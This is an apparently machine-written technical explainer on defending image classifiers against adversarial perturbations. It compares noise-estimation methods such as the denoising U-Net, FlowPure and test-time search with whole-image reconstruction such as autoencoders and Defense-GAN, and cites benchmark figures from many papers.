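# Estimating the Adversarial Perturbation or Reconstructing the Clean Image: Two Ways to Recover Attacked Images

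## The task: recovering an attacked image before it is classified

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "lorry". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, in which each layer computes its values from those of the previous layer. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier predicts the wrong class.

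*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) divides defences without a mathematical guarantee into three families: training the classifier to withstand attacks, detecting and rejecting attacked images, and cleaning the image before the classifier receives it. Recovery methods belong to the third family. Some estimate the attacker's change and subtract it, and others reconstruct the whole image.

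### How an attacker uses the gradient

A classifier with weights θ is trained to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true class y of an image x. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises.

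The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation d to the clean image x, producing the attacked image x' = x + d. Most research sets a cap, ε, on the change to any pixel value. A colour pixel has three such values (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. At ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers put pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, where the same cap is 8/255, or about 0.031, and some use both scales. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set ε to 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, which is about 77 on the larger scale, and to 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also point out that ε stops making sense as a limit above half the scale, because an attacker can then turn any image uniformly grey.

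Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say this kind of limit matches real-world threats poorly, but they defend it as a test because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 4 (0.0157 on the 0-to-1 scale), the sum shifts by about 23.6. Random changes of the same size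 mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.06.

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks in one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. On MNIST, with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, FGSM made one of the better networks of the time misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images.

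Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the limit. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues used α = 2 and ε = 8. With these settings, a pixel value of 120 might start at 123 after a random initial shift, then move to 125, 127 and 129. The projection would then move it back to 128, the highest value allowed.

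Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images to see how much a better start could strengthen the attack. The final losses were tightly clustered, and the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Carlini and colleagues were later more cautious, advising that no attack is the strongest against every model and that PGD is a starting point to adapt to each defence.

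### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which require one chosen wrong class. The cap ε describes the attacker's powers. The survey also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the network's weights, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. Knowledge matters most for recovery defences, because the attacker may know about the recovery model as well as the classifier.

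In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes d on the classifier alone, unaware that a recovery model stands in front of it. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes d on a substitute network and sends the result to the real system, which often works because images that fool one network tend to fool others. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the whole system and computes d on the recovery model and classifier together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, also lists an intermediate case, an attacker of limited knowledge who knows the defence's design but not its parameters.

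Security engineers assume that the attacker knows the design, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to defences against adversarial attacks, and call success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". An attack labelled "white-box" may still ignore the defence. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, called one of their test sets white-box because they had computed the attacks with full access to the classifier. The attacks took no account of the denoiser, and they acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" is the proper word.

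Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a system classifies correctly, therefore means nothing without the attack behind it. Mądry and colleagues give the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 network, with no recovery model, under a range of attacks at ε = 8:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy of the defended network | 64.2% |
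| FGSM on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network and the same cap. Someone who published only the second row could call the network nearly immune.

### The recovery pipeline and its two outputs

A recovery defence puts a second model in front of the classifier. This recovery model takes the attacked image x' and outputs a recovered image x̂, which the classifier f, whose weights stay fixed, then labels. The aim is for f(x̂) to equal f(x), the classifier's label for the clean image. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that recovered images must resemble the classifier's training images for its predictions to be reliable. The recovery model has no information about which images were attacked, so every image goes through it unless a separate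 detector sorts them first.

The two approaches differ in what the recovery model outputs. In noise estimation it outputs d̂, an estimate of the perturbation, and a subtraction does the rest:

x̂ = x' − d̂

In image reconstruction a model G outputs the picture itself:

x̂ = G(x')

Liao and colleagues built one network of each kind, and Bana, Loya and Kulkarni (2021) also compared the two directly in *Robust Recovery of Adversarial Examples*.

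In the earlier example, an attacker raised a pixel value from 120 to 128, so d = 8. If a noise-estimation network outputs d̂ = 5, the recovered value is 128 − 5 = 123, and a perturbation of 3 still reaches the classifier. If a reconstruction model outputs 118 for the same pixel, its error is 2 in the other direction. This error need not be left over from the attack, since the model may simply have made that part of the image slightly too dark. Without an attack, the pixel arrives as 120. A noise-estimation network that wrongly detects a perturbation of 1 changes it to 119, while the reconstruction model may well output 118 again.

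| | Arrives as | Noise estimation | Image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked pixel (clean value 120) | 128 | 128 − 5 = 123 | 118 |
| Unattacked pixel (clean value 120) | 120 | 120 − 1 = 119 | 118 |

Noise estimation subtracts an estimate d̂ of the perturbation d from the attacked image, so the result differs from the clean image by exactly d − d̂. An estimate of zero therefore leaves the attacked image unchanged. A reconstruction model has to produce the whole image that the classifier receives, so an output of zero gives a black image.

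### Measuring a recovered image

Fidelity is how close the recovered image is to the clean one. The simplest measure is the mean pixel error, the average of |x̂ − x| over all pixel values. Readers need to check its scale before comparing results. Liao and colleagues give an error of 0.0177 for untreated images at ε = 4, which cannot be on a scale from 0 to 1 because the largest possible error on that scale would be 4/255 (0.0157).

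Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (x̂ − x)², and expresses it in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is better, and halving every error raises it by about 6 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window on average brightness, contrast, and how closely their patterns of light and dark match. Identical images score 1.

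None of these numbers means much without the score of the attacked image before treatment. If an attack moves every value by exactly ε, the MSE is ε² and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/ε):

| ε | MSE | PSNR of the untreated attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 256 | 24.0 dB |

PGD may not change every pixel value by the full limit, and values close to 0 or 255 have little room to move in one direction, so a real attacked image scores at or somewhat above these figures. A recovered image that scores below them is further from the original than the attacked image was.

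Recovery can leave an image further from the clean original than the attack did. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025), a paper on purification (recovery with a generative model trained on clean images), lists PSNRs of 24.1, 24.1 and 26.0 dB for three purifiers. It does not state the ε for that comparison, but its default on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is 4. Untreated attacked images would score at least 36.1 dB at ε = 4 and 30.1 dB at ε = 8. SSIM can also fall after purification. In *MANI-Pure* (2025), untreated attacked CIFAR-10 images score about 0.82, and the purifiers range from 0.80, slightly worse than no treatment, to 0.93.

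In a comparison of three purifiers by Huang and colleagues, the best one raised a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet images attacked with 100-step PGD from 0.01% to 75.6%. Fidelity and accuracy are separate measurements. PSNR depends on the size of an error but not its direction, so random noise of ±4 on every value gives the same 36.1 dB as an attack that makes the classifier fail.

Recovery defences are judged on two measures of accuracy. Robust accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on attacked images that have passed through the recovery model, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unattacked images that have passed through the same model. Carlini and colleagues insist on reporting clean accuracy because, where attacks are rare and a successful one does little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary images may outweigh the benefit of the defence.

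### Why recover instead of retraining

The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the cap that most increases the loss, and the outer problem is to find the weights that make this worst-case loss small. The inner problem has to be solved repeatedly throughout training. A single attacked image takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the total computation at several times that of standard training.

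The protection from adversarial training also depends on the kind of perturbation in the training set, as *TARO* (2026) notes. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 70.7% accuracy when the attack caps the change to each pixel value, but only 8.5% when the cap applies to the sum of all the changes. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that adversarial training also substantially lowers accuracy on clean images.

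Recovery leaves the classifier unchanged, so it suits anyone who runs a classifier they cannot retrain. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) places it at the inference stage, when the defender controls only the input. The recovery model can also need relatively little training. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 clean ones and trained their model for fewer than 30 epochs (passes through the data), while the adversarially trained network they compared it with had needed 1.2 million images and about 200 epochs.

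It is less clear whether recovery protects as well as retraining the classifier. On ImageNet at ε = 4, the adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench* reach 26 to 64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks that includes tuned versions of PGD. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% under AutoAttack for their purifier and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training, which does not fit the *VanillaBench* figures. Huang and colleagues conclude that purification is well ahead on ImageNet, but they compare defences tested with different attacks (PGD, transferred PGD and AutoAttack), and we can't tell from an attack's name whether it was adaptive. On this evidence, the best retrained classifiers hold up better under strong attack, and the case for recovery is its convenience and its use against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

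Recovery also adds computation at run time, since the extra model processes every image. The delay can be long for purifiers built on diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it step by step. Nguyen and colleagues timed four configurations on one graphics processor and found that they took between 1.08 and 46.98 seconds per ImageNet image; Huang and colleagues report about 0.2 seconds for theirs. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the purifier DiffPure, reports that the time grows in proportion to how far the noising runs.

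Recovering images before classification also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the ImageNet figures that Huang and colleagues collected, an undefended classifier scores 80.55% on clean images, and the same architecture scores 68.22% when DiffPure processes the images first. Part of the reason is that a generative model can return a realistic image of the wrong class. Adding enough noise to hide the attack also hides the features that identify the object, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the theory behind diffusion purification guarantees a realistic image but not one of the same class. The recovery model is also a neural network, so an adaptive attacker can use its gradients.

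## Building a defence that estimates and subtracts the perturbation

A noise-estimation defence needs a network that outputs d̂, the estimate of the perturbation. Building one takes six steps:

1. Collect clean images x of the kind the classifier will receive.
2. Choose the attacks to train against, and a range of perturbation sizes ε rather than a single value.
3. Run the attacks on the clean images. Each pair of clean and attacked images gives a training target, d = x' − x.
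4. Train the network on the attacked images so that its output d̂ comes as close to d as possible.
5. At run time, subtract d̂ from every incoming image and clip the result to the valid range of 0 to 255. If a pixel value arrives as 3 and the network outputs 8, the subtraction gives −5 and clipping makes it 0.
6. Pass the recovered image to the classifier.

In step 3, FGSM needs a label to compute its gradient. Liao and colleagues advise using the class that the classifier predicts rather than the true label, because an attack computed from the true label can leak information about that label into the image. A network could then learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

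### Residual learning

The idea of predicting the noise instead of the picture comes from ordinary image denoising. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, treat a noisy image y as a clean image x plus noise v. Most earlier denoising networks learned to output x. Theirs, called DnCNN, learns a function R(y) ≈ v and recovers the clean image as y − R(y). This is residual learning, the residual being what remains of the noisy image once the clean one is taken away. The training loss is the squared error of the noise estimate:

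ℓ(Θ) = (1/2N) · Σ ‖R(yᵢ; Θ) − (yᵢ − xᵢ)‖²

Here Θ stands for the network's weights and N for the number of training pairs.

Estimating the noise should be easier than reconstructing the clean image because the noisy image is already very close to the clean one. A network that outputs the clean image has to learn to copy its input almost unchanged through many layers, while one that outputs the noise can start near zero and learn only the difference. Zhang and colleagues expect the advantage to be largest when the noise is weak. Adversarial perturbations are weak in this sense, since they rarely change a pixel value by more than 8 or 16, while the noise in the main DnCNN experiments had a standard deviation of 15, 25 or 50.

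They tested the argument by training the same network both ways on noise of standard deviation 25. The residual version converged faster and more steadily, and it reached a higher PSNR. It also relied on batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread during training. Without it, and with a standard optimiser, residual learning scored below TNRD, one of the leading methods of the time, which reached 28.92 dB. The finished DnCNN reached 29.23 dB. The untreated noisy images would score about 20.2 dB.

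Part of their explanation does not carry over to attacks. They suggest that batch normalisation and residual learning help each other because the noise is Gaussian, meaning its values are drawn at random from a bell curve, independently of the picture, but an adversarial perturbation depends on both the picture and the classifier.

The most important result for step 2 is that, in ordinary denoising, one model can handle a wide range of unknown noise levels with almost no loss in quality. Zhang and colleagues trained a single model on standard deviations from 0 to 55. At 25 it scored 29.16 dB, only 0.07 dB below the model trained for that level alone, and at 50 it matched the model trained only for 50.

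### The denoising U-Net

Liao and colleagues applied residual learning to attacked ImageNet photographs. They began with a denoising autoencoder, in which an encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of values and a decoder expands it again. Fine detail gets lost in the narrow middle, called the bottleneck. Their denoising U-Net adds connections around the bottleneck and outputs the perturbation instead of the picture.

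The encoder has five blocks. The first has two layers and the other four have three each. Every layer applies 3 × 3 filters, normalises the results and sets negative values to zero. In the first layer of each three-layer block, the filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height. The last block therefore works at a sixteenth of the original width and height, and each of its values depends on a large area of the image.

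The decoder has four blocks. Each one enlarges its input grid to match the output of an earlier encoder block, joins the two, and processes them together. Lateral connections carry the encoder's outputs to the decoder. They matter because a perturbation varies from one pixel to the next, and a sixteenth-size grid can't hold that much detail. A last layer turns the result into −d̂, with one number for every pixel value. The shortcut from input to output then adds −d̂ to x', giving the recovered image. Since the shortcut carries the picture, the layers in between only have to produce the correction.

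The network trains on the pixel error between the recovered image and the clean one. Because of the shortcut, that error is the same number as the error in d̂, so the training set decides what the network can remove. Liao and colleagues took 30 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked every image in seven ways:

| Attack | Networks attacked | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet50, one at a time | 3 |
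| FGSM | All three together | 1 |
| Repeated FGSM, with 2, 4 or 8 steps | All three together | 3 |

This turned 30,000 clean images into 210,000 attacked ones. For each attacked image, they drew ε at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16. They made another 70,000 attacked images from 10,000 other photographs and kept the version of the network with the lowest error on those. For testing, they also attacked a fourth network, Inception v4, which was not used in training.

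The U-Net reduced the pixel error but raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0% against attacks computed on the classifier itself at ε = 4.

### Training on classification as well as pixels

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, also used a U-Net, which they call a perturbation extractor, and trained it on two losses at once. For an input image X, which may be clean or attacked, the extractor outputs G(X). The total loss is

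loss = α · MSE(G(X), X − x) + β · CE(f(X − G(X)), y)

The first term is the mean squared error of the estimated perturbation. For a clean input, the target X − x is zero, so the extractor learns to leave clean images unchanged. The second term is the cross-entropy between the classifier f's prediction on the recovered image and y, the label f assigns to the clean image.

Both weights, α and β, are 1, but the two terms may not have equal influence. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, predicting no perturbation when ε = 8 gives a squared error of at most 0.001, while the cross-entropy of a misclassified image is often above 1. With pixels on that scale, the classifier's loss would dominate early training.

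The team attacked three classifiers on each of two datasets with PGD and two attacks that look for the smallest change that works. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) finds it by optimisation. DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat and takes the shortest step across it. The accuracies are percentages:

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 67.27 | 19.35 | 67.60 |
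| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 65.78 | 18.17 | 57.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 79.47 | 19.42 | 63.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 66.73 | 5.69 | 53.78 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 62.47 | 5.80 | 52.62 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 60.13 | 24.47 | 51.29 |

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, recovery restores about 83% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. This is far better than the pixel-trained U-Net's result, although the two experiments used different attacks and classifiers.

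The test favoured the extractor, which had trained on the same three attacks, computed on the same classifier. The attacks were also not designed to counter the extractor. Dong and colleagues do not give ε or report accuracy for clean images that have passed through the extractor. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers are also weak, since a good one exceeds 95% accuracy. VGG19's 24.47% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images in this test looks inconsistent with results elsewhere in the paper, where it scores between 3% and 13% under each of the three attacks separately.

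Their detection experiment is more revealing about what an extractor learns. They trained it on a single kind of attack, then trained a second network to decide from the extracted perturbation whether an image had been attacked. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results, in percent, for CIFAR-10 images attacked through ResNet50:

| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on C&W | Tested on DeepFool |
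|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.88 | 99.28 | 53.53 |
| C&W | 50.00 | 100.00 | 50.00 |
| DeepFool | 50.03 | 50.28 | 89.85 |

A system trained on PGD also detects C&W, but one trained on C&W misses PGD completely. Dong and colleagues attribute this to PGD perturbations having a simpler distribution than C&W ones. The scores depend on both the extractor and the detector, so they don't show which one failed. Changing the classifier under attack made little difference. An extractor trained on PGD images from ResNet50 did just as well on PGD images from MobileNetV2 and VGG19, so what the system learns depends more on the kind of attack than on the network attacked.

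Giving the network more information can also improve the estimate. An attacker computes d from a gradient that depends on the true label, which the defender doesn't have. Hong, Hong and Kong (2022), in *An Eye for an Eye*, compute the gradient at the attacked image once for every possible label, since one of those labels must be right. Their network takes the image and these gradient maps as input and outputs a correction to add to the image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0.01% to 86.96%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.34% to 94.37%. The method needs one gradient per class, so ten for CIFAR-10 but 1,000 for ImageNet. All three datasets they tested have ten classes.

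### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, estimate the perturbation in several small steps instead of one. They draw a straight line from the attacked image to the clean one:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x' + t · x, with t running from 0 to 1

Moving along this line at constant speed changes the image at the rate x − x', which is −d. The network takes a point on the line and the value of t as input, and is trained to output that rate. At run time, the defence starts from the incoming image and takes N steps, each adding 1/N of the network's current output. The steps would add up to exactly −d if the network were perfect. If it is imperfect, each step can correct the estimate using a slightly cleaner image.

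In training, Collaert and colleagues draw ε from a range that starts at zero, so the network also sees images with almost nothing to remove. They trained one version on PGD and one on C&W, and tested both with attacks on the classifier alone (accuracies in percent):

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.81 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on PGD | 96.00 | 92.23 | 91.45 |
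| CIFAR-10 | Trained on C&W | 95.96 | 87.33 | 94.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 80.73 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Trained on PGD | 80.75 | 52.90 | 66.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Trained on C&W | 80.84 | 28.67 | 75.51 |

Clean accuracy does not fall, which few recovery defences manage. The table also shows that the pattern Dong and colleagues found in detection occurs in recovery. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the version trained on C&W drops from 75.51% to 28.67% when tested against PGD. Collaert and colleagues suggest that PGD perturbations are larger and more spread out, so a network trained on them learns a more general correction. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, so testing on an easy dataset can hide most of the problem. The defence fails when the attacker has access to both networks, and the PGD-trained version keeps only 1.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong adaptive attack.

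Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, a paper on defending video classifiers, describe another weakness of mapping attacked inputs directly to clean ones. The two are so alike that a network can reach a low pixel error while leaving much of the adversarial pattern in place, which they call lazy learning. They therefore first replace a random part of the video with Gaussian noise, keeping between 20% and 60% of the values during training, so that copying the input no longer works. Averaged over two collections of human-action clips, this masking raised accuracy under PGD from 79.0% to 84.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 93.0%. The network now has to fill in the missing values as well as remove d, so the method is partly a reconstruction.

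Some recent networks predict noise without estimating the attacker's perturbation. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, use a U-Net whose output they mix with random noise and add to a voice recording. They train the U-Net so that a fixed speaker-recognition system still matches the recording to the right person. They never use d as a training target, so the added noise need not resemble it. The design is an alternative for images, but the experiments test it only on speech.

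### Finding a correction at test time

Unlike all the image defences above, the one in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need to learn from attacked images. It searches for a correction separately for each incoming image, much as an attacker searches for a perturbation. The defender doesn't know the true label, so they can't simply run the attack backwards and need a loss that doesn't depend on the label.

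They use a contrastive loss. It is low when randomly cropped and recoloured copies of one image produce similar features inside a network, and when different images produce different features. Mao and colleagues attach a small two-layer network to the classifier's last features and train it on clean images with this loss. Attacks on the classifier turn out to raise the contrastive loss too, although the attacker never aimed at it. The defence then looks for a counter-perturbation r that brings the loss, Lₛ, back down:

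r = argmin Lₛ(x' + r), with no entry of r larger than εᵥ

The search starts from a little random noise and takes 40 gradient steps, moving r back inside the limit after each step. In the notation used for the trained networks, d̂ = −r. Mao and colleagues set εᵥ to 2ε, which assumes the defender knows roughly how large the attack is.

The classifiers tested had already been through adversarial training, so the results measure what the defence adds to that training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the defence raised the accuracy of one of the best of these classifiers from 62.30% to 64.64% under 50-step PGD and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at ε = 4, it raised another classifier's accuracy from 28.52% to 31.32% under 20-step PGD.

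On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack does more damage than PGD before the correction and less after it. A likely reason is that some of the attacks in AutoAttack stop just across the boundary between two classes, where a small push in almost any direction can undo them. The correction also shortened the distance between an attacked image's features and their clean position by only about 10% on average, which suggests that it is partial. The attacks in these tests were not adapted to the defence, but Mao and colleagues argue that an attacker who also tries to keep the contrastive loss low weakens the main attack.

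Later work applies test-time search to CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a search that needs no extra network or training. It changes each pixel value by at most 4 to move the image's features as far as possible from where they started. The reasoning is that an attacked image's features start in the wrong place, though the same method risks moving a clean image's features away from the right place. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the method by using several views of the image to guide the search.

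Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, attack the attacked image again until its label changes, and take the new label as the answer. This works best on attacks that make the smallest possible change, because the image then lies just across the boundary of its original class. It is harder when the attacker had no access to gradients and ended far from the boundary, or when the attacker targeted a class to which the classifier had given a very low probability. The method would also change the label of a clean image, so it needs a detector to pass it only attacked ones. Morimoto and colleagues intend it for cases such as a tampered stop sign, where a car that only rejects the image still has no basis for deciding whether to stop.

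In methods of this kind, a variable called δ does not always estimate the attack. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) optimises a bounded δ while reconstructing the image, but uses δ to keep the reconstruction from reverting to the attacked image. The paper notes that δ does not exactly match the true perturbation.

### How noise estimation fails, and how to check

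**Part of the perturbation remains.** A builder who has the clean images can test for this by plotting d̂ against d for every pixel value and fitting a line through the origin. Its slope is

k = Σ d · d̂ / Σ d²

A perfect estimator gives a slope of k = 1. If k is 0.8 and the attack has ε = 16, a pixel changed by the full 16 is still off by about 3.2 on average after subtraction, in the attacker's direction. Liao and colleagues made this plot for their pixel-trained U-Net and found a slope below 1.

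Minimising squared error encourages such caution. Suppose a network can infer only that a pixel value has a 75% chance of having gone up by 8 and a 25% chance of having gone down by 8. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 4. Subtracting it leaves half of the perturbation in three cases out of four and increases the error from 8 to 12 in the fourth, but the average squared error still falls from 64 to 48. A low pixel error therefore does not rule out the lazy learning that Tang and colleagues describe, so the builder should also measure the classifier's accuracy on the recovered images.

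**Too much is subtracted.** The slope is above 1. Liao and colleagues saw this when they trained the same U-Net on the classifier's outputs instead of on pixels. The estimates were also widely scattered around the line, and the recovered images ended up further from the clean ones than the attacked images had been. A drop in PSNR after recovery reveals this problem. If the attack has a known cap ε, a simpler test is to look for entries of d̂ larger than ε in magnitude, since each must be wrong by at least the excess.

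**Clean images acquire a pattern.** The network can estimate a nonzero perturbation even for an unattacked image. Testing for this means measuring both the average size of d̂ and the accuracy on clean images, since a large d̂ may barely lower accuracy. The U-Net of Liao and colleagues, whose training attacks started at ε = 1, changed clean images by 0.0150 on average, nearly as much as the 0.0177 of a real attack at ε = 4. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points because the pattern was not in a direction that misleads the classifier. Training can address the cause by including clean images, as Dong and colleagues did, or by letting ε go down to zero, as Collaert and colleagues did. Test-time search can't be fixed this way because it has no training set, and in the experiments of Mao and colleagues, clean accuracy tended to fall as they allowed larger corrections.

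**An unfamiliar attack gets through.** The network may estimate a perturbation near zero because the real one doesn't look like those it trained on. Nobody can see this at run time, since an estimate near zero is also correct for a clean image. The defence therefore has to be checked before deployment, by leaving one kind of attack out of training, testing on it, and repeating this for each kind. At least one attack should use the full perturbation size allowed, as PGD does, and at least one should search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, as C&W does.

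Holding out a different network is a weaker test. Liao and colleagues tested on attacks computed through the unseen Inception v4, but the attacks were FGSM and four-step FGSM, both of them in the training set. A defence can perform differently even on closely related attacks. The network that Hong and colleagues trained on PGD reached 89.72% against PGD and 73.44% against FGSM, although FGSM is the simpler attack.

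An attacker can also rotate, shift or warp an image instead of adding a small perturbation. The difference x' − x is then no longer small. If an edge between pixel values of 40 and 200 moves by one pixel, the difference there is 160, twenty times the usual cap of 8. A network trained on small perturbations has not been trained to estimate differences this large. Testing on slightly shifted and rotated images reveals this weakness, but subtraction is not a suitable way to fix it. *NAPPure* (2025), for instance, estimates the clean image and the parameters of the distortion together.

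## Building a defence that regenerates the whole image

A reconstruction model doesn't need an estimate of what the attacker added. Most of the models below are trained only on clean images, so the builder doesn't have to choose attacks to train on. The builder does have to decide how much of the incoming image the model can use. Using too much lets the perturbation through, but using too little leaves the model to fill in missing content that may not match the original.

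### Autoencoders with a bottleneck

An autoencoder, the design that Liao and colleagues started from, has an encoder E and a decoder D. Training minimises the squared error between the output and the clean image:

loss = (1/N) · Σ ‖D(E(xᵢ + nᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

In a plain autoencoder, n is zero. In a denoising autoencoder, n is random noise or an adversarial perturbation, so the network learns to remove it. The encoder's output, called the code, is the bottleneck. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if the code has only 256, the decoder can't reproduce every possible input. Training then favours patterns common in clean images.

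The cost of this is easiest to see when both halves are linear. The best linear autoencoder keeps the 256 directions in which clean images vary most and drops the rest. If P stands for that operation, with every image measured from the average image, the recovered image is P(x + d) and its error splits into two parts:

‖x̂ − x‖² = ‖x − Px‖² + ‖Pd‖²

The term ‖x − Px‖² is the squared size of the image detail that the code can't hold, and ‖Pd‖² is the squared size of the perturbation that remains after reconstruction. A narrower bottleneck loses more detail but lets less of the perturbation through. If d were random noise, a twelfth of its squared size (256/3,072) would get through on average. More of an adversarial perturbation may get through, because the attacker can use the same patterns that the code preserves.

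According to Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, Gu and Rigazio proposed denoising autoencoders as a defence against attacks in 2014. The best-known version is MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017. It passes each image through an autoencoder, or through one picked at random from a collection. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) compared MagNet with their own method on MNIST, using transferred FGSM attacks at ε = 77. Across eight pairings of classifier and substitute network, accuracy ranged from 46% to 76% with MagNet and from 21% to 81% with no defence. In one pairing, MagNet lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 67.6%.

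### Searching for the nearest image a model can produce

Samangouei and colleagues replace the encoder with a search. They start from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G turns a random vector z into an image while a critic C scores how real images look. The two networks train against each other on clean images:

min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

The critic learns to score real images above generated ones, and the generator learns to close the gap. At run time the weights of G stay fixed, and the defence looks for the z whose image comes closest to the incoming one:

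1. Draw R random vectors z.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x'‖².
3. Keep the vector with the smallest error, z*.
4. Pass G(z*) to the classifier.

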